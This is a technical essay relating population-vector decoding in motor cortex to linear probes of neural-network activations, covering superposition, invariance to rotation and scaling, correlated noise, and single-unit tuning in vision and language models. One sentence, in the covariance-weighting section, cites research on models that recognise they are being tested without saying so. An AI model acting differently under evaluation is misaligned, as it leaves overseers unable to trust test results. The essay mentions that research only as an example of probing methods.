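Linear probes can still work if only a few features are active in any one text. Garg and colleagues separate the claim that a network stores features linearly from the claim that a linear probe can recover them, which researchers often treat as the same. They prove that, for s active features out of m, roughly s² log m units are enough for linear probes to recover every feature to within a fixed error. The total number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the units required. A nonlinear decoder needs only about s log(m/s) units, so a network could store features linearly that no linear probe can recover.

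They also show that concept directions need not be orthogonal to one another, as long as each probe's weights are nearly orthogonal to every other feature's concept direction. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the cat probe is orthogonal to the happy direction and the happy probe is orthogonal to the cat direction, so both features can be read out perfectly. The corrected arrows for the two neurons worked the same way.

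### One binary concept

Many probes for language models only have to say whether a concept is present. M then becomes a single number z, which is 1 with the concept and 0 without it, and B becomes a single column β:

r = b + zβ

The average activity over many texts is b + β when the concept is present and b when it is absent, so β is the difference between the two averages. The unnormalised sum B′(r − b) becomes β·(r − b), which is a linear probe whose weights are the mean difference. This mean-difference probe is therefore the population vector for a one-dimensional variable.

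In one dimension there are only two preferred directions, present and absent. Even if coverage is uneven, with 90 units becoming more active with the concept and 10 less active, B′B is a single number, β·β, and therefore a multiple of the one-by-one identity. The optimal linear estimator divides the mean-difference score by β·β, so that the result averages 1 with the concept and 0 without it. This changes only the scale, which a suitable threshold compensates for. The best-known weakness of the population vector, its bias towards crowded axes, therefore does not affect a mean-difference probe for a single concept. Interference from other concepts still affects the probe, because they act as columns that the one-column equation leaves out.

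### Rotating the units

So far the sum has weighted each neuron's preferred direction by both its tuning strength and its change in rate. Georgopoulos and colleagues used unit vectors in 1986, weighted only by the change in rate. Chase and colleagues also used unit vectors, but divided each neuron's change in rate by its tuning strength. All three versions give the same direction if every neuron is equally strongly tuned. In the earlier example of four neurons, the one that prefers right has twice the tuning strength of the others, so the versions differ. For a reach at 45°, the sum used so far gives 22°, the 1986 version gives 34° and the version from Chase and colleagues gives 45°.

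This seems to favour normalising, and for neurons it often makes sense. In a network it runs into a difficulty, because the result depends on which axes define the units. Suppose someone replaces the two neurons from the earlier example with two new units, (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and (r₁ + r₂)/√2. This is a rotation of activation space by 45°, and it loses no information. The new units prefer −67.5° and 22.5°, with tuning strengths of 0.54 and 1.31. For a movement at 90°, the decoders now give these results:

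| Decoder | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised vote | 45° | 90° |
| 1986 vote | 45° | 67.5° |
| Unnormalised sum, B′(r − b) | 45° | 45° |
| Optimal linear estimator | 90° | 90° |

The last two decoders give the same output after any rotation Q. The rotation replaces r − b with Q(r − b) and B with QB. Since Q′Q is the identity, B′Q′Q(r − b) = B′(r − b) and B′Q′QB = B′B. The output of the other two decoders can change, because they use the length of each row of B and a rotation mixes the rows.

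Nobody would rotate motor cortex in this way, because the new axes would be mixtures of neurons rather than actual cells. In many transformers, however, an engineer can fold the normalisation layers' per-unit scale factors into the weights that read from and write to the residual stream, then rotate the stream and apply matching rotations to those weights. The outputs stay the same, although every unit is now a mixture of the old ones. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity which changes under such a rewriting belongs to the particular set of weights, and not to the function the model computes. On this view, the preferred directions of single residual-stream units and the spread of those directions tell us little about the model. Rotation does preserve the lengths of the concept directions and the angles between them.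 Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a real fact about that model, but they want evidence that it recurs across training runs before anyone generalises from it.

Stretching is a harder test than rotation. If one unit's output doubles, an unpenalized regression probe halves that unit's weight when refitted, and its predictions stay the same. The mean difference for that unit doubles, so the unit's contribution to the score quadruples. Ridge regression's predictions also change, because its penalty depends on the size of the weights.

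In a transformer, the dot products of query and key vectors determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Yao and colleagues show that in ordinary attention an engineer can stretch the queries and compensate in the keys without changing the model's function. A mean-difference probe on either the queries or the keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The same analysis shows why probe weights and concept directions are different kinds of object, although both are lists of N numbers. In the two-neuron example, the concept direction for upward movement is (0, 0.71) and the least-squares weights for reading it are (−1, 1.41). Adding those weights to the activity to signal "up" would instead produce the pattern for a movement with three parts up and one part left. Yao and colleagues cite published work that uses probe weights for steering. They say this can be justified,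 but only with an explicit assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in activation space.

### Inverting a model or fitting to labels

Both methods need examples with known answers, but a linear probe is fitted to predict the answer from the activity, whereas a population vector starts by predicting each neuron's activity from the answer. This takes a separate regression for each neuron, with only three coefficients for reaches on a flat surface, so it needs little data. Chase and colleagues typically obtained good control of a cursor after three to five rounds of eight targets. The population vector's weighted sum then inverts these single-neuron regressions to estimate direction from activity. The optimal linear estimator starts from the same regressions and uses B′B to account for overlap between neurons.

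A regression probe predicts the movement from all the rates at once, an approach Inoue and colleagues call direct regression. With 4,096 units and a constant, ordinary least squares needs at least 4,097 examples for a unique solution, which is one reason researchers add a ridge penalty. The mean-difference probe is closer to the population vector because it sets each weight separately.

The methods are closely related when the tuning equation is correct. Suppose the training movements cover all directions evenly, the noise is independent and equally large in every neuron, and there is plenty of data. The regression probe then computes

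(B′B + λI)⁻¹B′(r − b)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of each movement component. If λ is close to zero, this is the optimal linear estimator. If λ is very large, B′B hardly matters and the result is proportional to B′(r − b), the unnormalised population vector.

In the two-neuron example, the probe's average output for a movement at 90° points to 90° without noise. It points to 63° when the noise variance is half the squared tuning strength, and approaches 45° as the noise grows. The probe minimises its average error over all movements, so it relies less on the axis along which the neurons provide little signal. A ridge penalty on the probe's weights has the same effect as extra independent noise. For a binary concept, an extremely strong penalty turns ridge regression into the mean-difference probe, apart from scale. Noise shared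 between neurons changes the weights in other ways, and a decoder that accounts for it needs an estimate of the noise covariance.

The optimal linear estimator and direct regression can give different results when the tuning equation is wrong. Inoue and colleagues simulated 36 neurons whose rates included the speed term, then fitted the usual equation without it. For one neuron, the fitted baseline was 32.5 spikes per second instead of the true 30. Such errors cancelled across the population when preferred directions were evenly spread. When most of the neurons preferred leftward movements, the optimal linear estimator overshot the targets on the left and produced crooked paths, while direct regression on the same simulated activity produced straight, accurate ones.

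Speed acted as an extra column of B that the tuning model lacked. Direct regression never estimates B, but it could find weights for which the speed contributions nearly cancelled, much as subtracting unit B removed cooking from the score for French. This was possible because the training movements covered the same range of speeds in all 16 directions. If all the fast movements had gone to the right, the regression could have yielded weights that predicted rightward movement from speed, and its estimate for a fast movement to the left would have been inaccurate.

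## Derivation: what shared variation does to votes and to probe weights

Adding up the neurons' votes works because their errors partly cancel. How well the errors cancel depends on how much of the error the neurons share and on whether the shared part resembles the signal.

### Why averaging works

Suppose N neurons respond identically to a movement, apart from noise with variance σ² in each neuron's rate. If the noise is independent across neurons, the variances add, so the sum of the rates has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has variance σ²/N. With 475 neurons, the noise in the average is typically about 1/22 as large as the noise in one neuron.

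If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ² to the variance of the sum. The average then has variance

(σ²/N)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For N = 475 and ρ = 0.1, the bracket is 48.4, so the 475 neurons give about the same variance as ten independent ones. Recording more neurons would hardly reduce it, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ², which is what ten independent neurons would give.

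A correlation of 0.1 is realistic. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while showing the same stimulus many times, and found an average correlation of 0.12. They asked why trained observers are often no better at detecting subtle changes than one of their own neurons, even though the brain could pool many. Shared noise is a possible answer, since with a correlation of 0.12, averaging any number of neurons reduces noise no more than averaging about eight independent ones.

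### Shared noise that cancels and shared noise that doesn't

That limit applies to an average, but a decoder can use other weights. Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, give the example of a sum whose weights alternate between +1 and −1. Divided by N, this sum has variance σ²(1 − ρ)/N. The subtraction cancels the shared noise, so the variance is lower when the noise is positively correlated than when it is independent.

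The population vector is more like this alternating sum than like an average. If every neuron's rate rises by the same amount, the population vector changes by that amount times the sum of the preferred directions, which is zero if those directions are evenly spread. A uniform correlation of 0.1 would therefore reduce the variance of the population vector by 10%.

The result is very different if neurons with similar preferred directions share more noise. Suppose the correlation between two neurons is ρ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θᵢ and θⱼ are their preferred directions. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.1 for neurons that prefer the same direction and −0.1 for neurons that prefer opposite ones. If coverage is even and every tuning strength is one, each component of the decoded movement has variance

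σ²[ρ + 2(1 − ρ)/N]

compared with 2σ²/N for independent noise. With 475 neurons, this comes to 0.104σ² instead of 0.004σ², and the population is worth about 19 independent neurons. The average correlation between neurons is close to zero here, so its size gives no warning. The damage comes from the pattern. When the noise raises the rates of neurons that prefer right and lowers the rates of those that prefer left, it reproduces β₁, the pattern that a real movement to the right would add. No decoder can tell the two apart from the firing rates.

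Motor cortex probably has some noise of this kind. Abbott and Dayan cite recordings from motor and parietal cortex, by a group that included Georgopoulos, in which correlations were larger between neurons with overlapping tuning curves. The 1988 simulations did not include such noise.

Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, review attempts to measure how much information a decoder loses by ignoring correlations. In pairs of neurons, including pairs from macaque motor cortex, the loss was usually at most about 10%. They warn against extrapolating from pairs to populations. In one model, correlations of at most 0.1 changed the information in a pair by less than 1%, but cut the information in a few thousand neurons by a factor of almost 25.

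"Information" here means linear Fisher information, which measures how finely a linear decoder can distinguish nearby values of a variable. The signal direction is the direction in which average activity changes with that variable. According to the theory of information-limiting correlations, only noise along this direction can cap information as the population grows. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains why such noise should exist. Cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons, so it inherits the noise in that input along with the signal, and adding cortical neurons cannot average that noise away.

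Experimenters disagree about whether recordings show a ceiling on information. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice watching moving gratings. They shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which preserves its tuning and its own variability but removes the correlations. Shuffling increased the information about the direction of motion in every dataset. They predicted from how information grew with the number of neurons that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information carried by the area's hundreds of thousands.

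Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached a different conclusion using larger recordings, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. They split the noise into perpendicular components and measured how closely each aligned with the signal direction. The largest components overlapped with the signal, but not enough to impose a ceiling on information. In one mouse, they estimated that information grows roughly as N^0.52, so doubling the number of neurons would raise it by about 43%. They also point out that a curve with a ceiling can fit a limited range of data well even when no ceiling exists.

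Both groups find that shared noise makes the neurons partly redundant, so they disagree mainly about extrapolation. Averbeck and colleagues argue that information must eventually level off, because the brain cannot have more information about a stimulus than the eye supplies. Moosavi and colleagues accept that limit but leave it out of their theory.

### In a network, the noise is mostly other features

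Someone fitting a probe already has every unit in the layer, so they rarely need to extrapolate to larger populations. The direction of the shared variation still matters, because variation along the concept direction limits the probe's accuracy whatever weights it uses.

For a probe, the noise is the variation among texts that share a label. If features add linearly and vary independently of one another, the covariance matrix of this noise is

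Σ = v₁a₁a₁′ + v₂a₂a₂′ + …

Each a is the concept direction of another feature, v is the variance of that feature's value across the texts, and aa′ is the table of products of a's entries. Every other feature therefore adds its own pattern of shared noise. In the example of French and cooking, the cooking direction is (1, 1). If half the texts are about cooking, v is 0.25, and the two units have equal noise with a correlation of 1.

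In the brain, noise correlations come largely from the circuit and the animal's state. A probe's Σ also depends on which texts the researcher collected. If the sample has no cooking texts, Σ doesn't include the shared noise from cooking, and a probe fitted to that sample has no data from which to learn to correct for it.

Superposition makes some of this interference unavoidable. Suppose a network stores three features in two units, along directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A probe along each direction outputs 1 when only its own feature is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is, so a threshold can separate these cases. When two features are active, their probes both output 0.5. When all three are active, the activity cancels to zero, as it would for a text with none of the features. Different weights would not remove the interference, because no nonzero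 weight vector in two dimensions can be perpendicular to both of the other features' directions.

Garg and colleagues' capacity result is that roughly s² log m units are enough for s active features out of m. It comes from keeping this interference small. If the total error must stay below ε and all the active features could shift a probe's output in the same direction, each must contribute less than ε/s. Random directions in N units overlap by about 1/√N, so N must be at least about s²/ε². The log m factor accounts for the largest overlaps among the m features.

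This guarantee covers the worst case. With 100 active features and 4,096 units, the typical interference was about 16% of the signal, because overlaps of opposite sign mostly cancel. If 100 overlaps of typical size all had the same sign, the interference would be 156%. A network that still works with occasional errors could therefore represent more features than the guarantee allows.

Garg and colleagues also prove that any linear scheme with the same guarantee needs at least about (s²/log s) log(m/s) units, so no other linear arrangement would do much better. Their proof uses a graph in which each feature is a dot, and a line joins two features if either one's probe responds to the other by more than ε/s. With too few units, every large enough group of features contains at least one such line. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2s other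 features. At least s of these push the probe's output in the same direction, so a text with those s features active would push the error past ε. The bound also holds for features that are simply present or absent, and adding a threshold or an activation function to the probe makes little difference.

### Weighting by the covariance

A probe can suppress shared noise if the noise doesn't lie entirely along the concept direction. Let Δ be the mean difference between texts with the concept and texts without it, and let both classes have the same noise covariance Σ. The output y = w·h then differs between the classes by w·Δ on average and has variance w′Σw within each class. A natural measure of separation is the difference divided by the standard deviation:

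S = w·Δ / √(w′Σw)

At the maximum, a small change in w makes no difference to S, which requires Σw to be a multiple of Δ. The best weights are therefore

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

and they give S² = Δ′Σ⁻¹Δ. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. If all the units have equal and independent noise, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and w is proportional to the mean difference. The optimal linear estimator, by contrast, corrects for overlap in tuning but does not use Σ.

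Suppose only the first of two units carries the concept, so Δ = (1, 0). Both have noise variance 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. Then

| Σ | | | Σ⁻¹ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| 0.8 | 1 | | −2.22 | 2.78 |

The mean-difference probe uses the first unit alone and has a separation of 1. The first column of Σ⁻¹ gives better weights, proportional to (1, −0.8). The signal in y is still 1, but the noise variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The noise standard deviation is therefore 0.6, and the separation rises to 1.67. If the noise is Gaussian and the classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. The second unit alone would perform at chance, but subtracting 0.8 times its activity removes much of the noise in the first.

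The effect of the same correlation depends on how the two units respond to the concept:

| Mean difference in units 1 and 2 | Separation with independent noise | Correlation 0.8, mean-difference probe | Correlation 0.8, weights Σ⁻¹Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Averbeck and colleagues describe the same rule for pairs of neurons. Positive noise correlation reduces information when the two neurons respond to the stimulus in the same way, and increases it when they respond in opposite ways. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) lists recordings from retina and cortex in which particular patterns of correlation improved the code.

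When the mean differences are 1 and 0.8, the best weights are proportional to (1, 0). The second unit responds strongly to the concept but gets no weight. Moosavi and colleagues derive a formula that explains why. Adapted to two classes, it is

new S² = old S² + (p − d)²/u

Here d is the added unit's own mean difference, p is the difference we would predict from its noise correlations with the units already in the probe, and u is the part of its noise variance that we cannot predict from those units. In the example, p is 0.8 and u is 0.36. With d = 0, S² rises from 1 to 2.78, so the separation S is 1.67, as found above. With d = 0.8, d equals p, and adding the unit leaves S² at 1.

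Weighting by the inverse covariance also removes the mean-difference probe's dependence on scale. With w = Σ⁻¹Δ, the scores stay the same after any invertible linear transformation of the activation space, including a rescaling of a transformer's queries or keys.

However, Σ is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 units, so researchers usually avoid estimating it explicitly. Least squares with a binary label gives weights proportional to the sample version of Σ⁻¹Δ. Logistic regression approaches the same direction when there is plenty of data and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Ridge regression gives more stable weights, but they lie closer to the mean difference.

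The weights can also make the probe worse than the mean difference if the correlation changes. When the two-unit probe is trained on texts with a correlation of 0.8 and applied to texts with none, its separation drops to 0.78, while that of the mean difference stays at 1. On texts with a correlation of −0.8, the probe's separation drops to 0.59. A new mix of topics could change the correlation like this even if the network stays the same.

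Researchers still use both kinds of probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which is about models that recognise a test without saying so, computes a mean-difference direction and trains a linear classifier for each of three labels.

### A weight is not a tuning curve

In a population vector, the weights come from the neurons' tuning, so they show how each neuron votes. In the probe with weights of 1 and −0.8, the second unit does not respond to the concept at all, but a reader might mistake its negative weight for a vote against the concept.

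Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain-imaging researchers about this mistake. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A filter has to pick up the signal and suppress everything else, so its weights reflect both tasks. In one of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the other only 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

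The practical risk is that a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question because its weights are large, or overlook relevant tissue because its weights are small. The sign of a weight is no more reliable than its size.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the pattern. For a single probe, it is

a = Σₓw / var(y)

where Σₓ is the covariance of the activations over all the examples, from both classes together. Up to scale, each entry of a is the covariance between one unit's activation and the probe's output. For the two-unit probe, the result is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first unit carries the concept. More generally, if w = Σ⁻¹Δ, the pattern is always proportional to Δ. The tuning that a fitted probe's weights obscure is therefore just the mean difference, the same quantity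 that sets the weights in the one-dimensional population vector.

Current brain imaging studies use this correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because decoders often cancel correlated noise by putting weight on places with no relevant signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions.

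A pattern can also mislead, because it includes anything that varies with the label. Suppose 75% of the French texts in a sample are about cooking, but 25% of the others are. The mean difference is then 1.5 for unit A and 0.5 for unit B, even though B responds only to cooking. Least squares would still give the weights 1 and −1, which detect French correctly. In this case the filter better shows how to detect French, but neither the filter nor the pattern reliably shows which units respond to it.

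A feature's probe and its concept direction can be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the concept directions share a large common component and all the probes share a different one, perpendicular to the first. The sizes of these components can be set so that any two concept directions have a cosine of about 0.9 with each other, while each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own concept direction. The probes still read every feature accurately, as long as few features are active at once and there are enough units. Mean-difference probes would do badly on this code, because each would respond about 90% as strongly to any other feature as to its own. The construction is a mathematical possibility, not a finding about real models. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the probes and concept directions have length close to one, each probe must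 lie close to its own concept direction.

A probe can also be described in terms of examples instead of units. Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activation vectors, without losing performance on the task. They report that the resulting probes are unaffected by stretching, rotating or shifting the activation space. In some cases, they attribute part of a probe's poor performance after fine-tuning (further training of the model) to simple transformations of this kind, so the probe's weights can go out of date even when the model's representation has changed less than the poor performance suggests.

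## Measurements of single units: do networks have anything like preferred directions?

A unit's weight in a fitted probe may be a poor guide to what the unit responds to. To find that out, a researcher has to vary one property of the input and record one unit at a time, as Georgopoulos and colleagues did in motor cortex.

### Curve detectors

The closest match to motor cortex neurons is in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one layer that respond to curved edges. Each unit has a preferred orientation, meaning the way the curve faces, and its activation falls off on either side in a roughly Gaussian bump. As the curve rotates, one unit's activation falls and another's rises, so the ten units together cover most orientations. The units emerged from training on the photographs' labels,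 without any explicit training to detect curves.

The researchers first measured tuning curves with natural images, then drew artificial curves to set the orientation and radius exactly. The best drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The units still responded when colour, brightness and radius changed, but some tiny changes in orientation or curvature made the activation jump, so the tuning is less smooth than a cosine.

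The curve detectors' tuning is also narrower than cosine tuning. At 45° from its preferred direction, a neuron with cosine tuning still has 71% of its peak response above baseline, whereas the most closely studied curve detector is near its threshold. The 1988 proof allows narrow tuning, but each part of the circle then needs its own units, whereas cosine tuning requires only balance between the axes. The ten curve detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help fill the gaps, but they have no single preferred orientation and so could not contribute to a population vector in the usual way.

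*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses another method to fill a gap in the orientations that single units prefer. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. One of these directions, a weighted sum of units, responds to curves at an orientation that no single unit prefers.

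Cammarata and colleagues also argue that curve detectors have no important second function. One of them labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of one unit's expected activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors, including faint curves that the labeller missed, and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. That is plausible, but it relies on errors to explain almost half of the unit's activation.

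### Neurons tuned to number

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons tuned to number in 17 language models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of the units in the MLPs, the parts of a transformer layer that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

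In each model, they picked the neuron whose activation correlated best with n on some of the numbers. Its correlation with n on the other numbers was between 0.68 and 0.98, far above chance in all 17 models. Testing on held-out numbers is necessary because a large model has so many neurons that some will fit any small sample by luck. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons selective for a single concept, such as Paris. In one model, the best of these neurons separated the concept from other text by about six standard deviations in the sample used to choose them, but by about two on new examples.

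The shape of the tuning depended on how the neurons were chosen. Ranking neurons by their correlation with n favours those whose activation rises or falls steadily. A neuron that peaks at n = 20 and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation close to zero, however sharply tuned it is. This ranking returned no neurons with bell-shaped tuning in any model.

Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activation on held-out numbers. They called a neuron bell-shaped if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line and had its turning point between 5 and 36. By this standard every model had hundreds or thousands of bell-shaped neurons, although their share of the 30 best-fitting neurons varied:

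| Model family | Bell-shaped share of top 30 | Correlation between digit and word tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

The last column comes from a test of whether the neurons respond to quantity or just to particular digits. Wu and colleagues took the bell-shaped neurons found with digits ("17"), measured their tuning again with words ("seventeen"), and correlated the two curves. For one Llama neuron that peaks near 18, the correlation was 0.96. The averages are less impressive, because randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models already had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. The bell-shaped neurons were far above that baseline in Phi but only modestly above it in one of the Mistral models. Many of these neurons therefore respond partly to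 quantity and partly to the way the number is written.

Neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily with n are closer to the motor cortex tuning equation than bell-shaped neurons are, although the bell-shaped ones look more like curve detectors. The equation is linear in the components of the movement, and in one dimension it becomes r = b + kn. The only preferred directions are then up and down the number line, and the sign of k shows which one a neuron has. A bell-shaped neuron has a preferred value instead, and its activation is not linear in n.

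Wu and colleagues also derive how a model should space numbers along a single internal scale if its readout is equally noisy everywhere and training rewards it for telling apart the numbers that occur most often. The best scale gives each number room in proportion to its frequency. If the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n, the scale is logarithmic, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 20 and 40. The derivation doesn't predict the tuning of individual neurons.

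### Counts that lie on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found preferred values in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, which is not given directly in its input. They found ten features that respond to different ranges of this count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65.

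Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The features respond to wider ranges at higher counts, which is also typical of how brains represent number. But a place cell is a single neuron, and each of these features is a direction in activation space, from a learned dictionary of 10 million features.

When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe still predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

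A simplified example shows how a linear probe can succeed anyway. Suppose each feature's tuning curve is a triangle with a height of 1 that falls to zero at its neighbours' peaks. At a count of 43, the features with preferred counts of 40 and 50 have activations of 0.7 and 0.3. A probe that weights each activation by the feature's preferred count gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43. The probe is linear in the activations even though no feature is linear in the count. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress until they saw from the learned features what to look for.

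They give two reasons why storing the count along a line would work badly. First, the line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable despite noise, and the model's normalisation steps would then squeeze the far end together. Second, the model has to compare the count to the line width. If it stored both numbers on lines, their dot product would be proportional to the product of the two numbers, which keeps growing and has no peak where they are equal. On a circle, the dot product is largest when the two directions match, as in the tuning equation.

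In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The rotation raises the cosine between the best-matching vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1. The head therefore responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, so their responses peak at different distances from the end of the line.

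### Reading a circle with one probe or two

Days of the week are closer to reach directions, because they repeat. Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange days and months in order around circles (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They looked for features that no rotation can split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test, because a model can store them as two separate features.

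Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1. The table shows what a single linear readout gets from it, first along the axis that points to Monday, and then along the axis that best predicts the day's number:

| Day | Readout along Monday's axis | Best linear estimate of day number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (1) | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Tuesday (2) | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| Wednesday (3) | −0.22 | 2.2 |
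| Thursday (4) | −0.90 | 4.0 |
| Friday (5) | −0.90 | 5.8 |
| Saturday (6) | −0.22 | 6.2 |
| Sunday (7) | 0.62 | 5.0 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the Monday axis detects Mondays perfectly, but the same readout cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, just as one cosine-tuned neuron could not distinguish movements at +60° and −60°. The best estimate of the day's number explains only 66% of the variance and puts Sunday before Friday. Tilting the Monday axis slightly would give all seven days different values, but some would be less than a quarter as far apart as neighbouring days are on the circle, so a little noise would mix them up.

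Two readouts at right angles recover the position completely. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe with two outputs, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α is the number of the day of the week. These outputs correspond to m₁ and m₂ for a reach on a flat surface.

They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In the early layers, moving the activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations for that word. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so a model can have this geometry without being able to do the arithmetic.

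### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A monkey can reach in any direction between two targets, and its motor cortex neurons then fire at intermediate rates. It is less clear whether a language model represents points between two days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

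In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but argue that they don't represent time. With explicit clock times the shift was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside that plane.

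As a prompt became less definite about which of two days it meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the line from the centre to one day, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. The length of a population vector can similarly carry information separately from its direction.

Gupta and colleagues also took 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. To find out why, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven activations together.

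They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that days of the week are especially likely to have separate states, since language has only seven names for them. Continuous concepts may behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved representations for several, including colour and temperature. When the researchers moved activations along those curves, the model's descriptions also changed smoothly.

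When a network represents a quantity along a curve, the best probe direction can also depend on the quantity's value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trained probes for a language model's estimate of the average of a series of numbers, and found that the probe direction rotates as the average changes. A probe fitted to a narrow range of values may therefore fail outside it, and tracking the quantity across the whole range takes at least two probe directions.

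The evidence for the population vector had a similar gap. Georgopoulos and colleagues tested eight directions and relied on a fitted cosine for the directions in between. Researchers who fit a smooth curve through a few average activations likewise need to check it on values between the ones they measured.

### Concepts with nothing to cover

Many of the concepts that people most want to detect have no range of values. Requests, for example, are labelled as either malicious or not. A unit's preference for such a concept has only a sign, and nothing like a preferred orientation. Categories such as dog breeds are numerous but have no natural order, and a text about one breed usually isn't partly about another. Coverage has no clear meaning for either kind of concept, because there is no space of values over which the units' preferences could be spread.

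### Does the residual stream have natural axes?

Curve detectors and number-tuned neurons both occur where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Rotating the axes there would change what the network computes, so the single units have a special status. The residual stream, where researchers often fit probes, has no such function, so its units should be no more meaningful than random mixtures of them.

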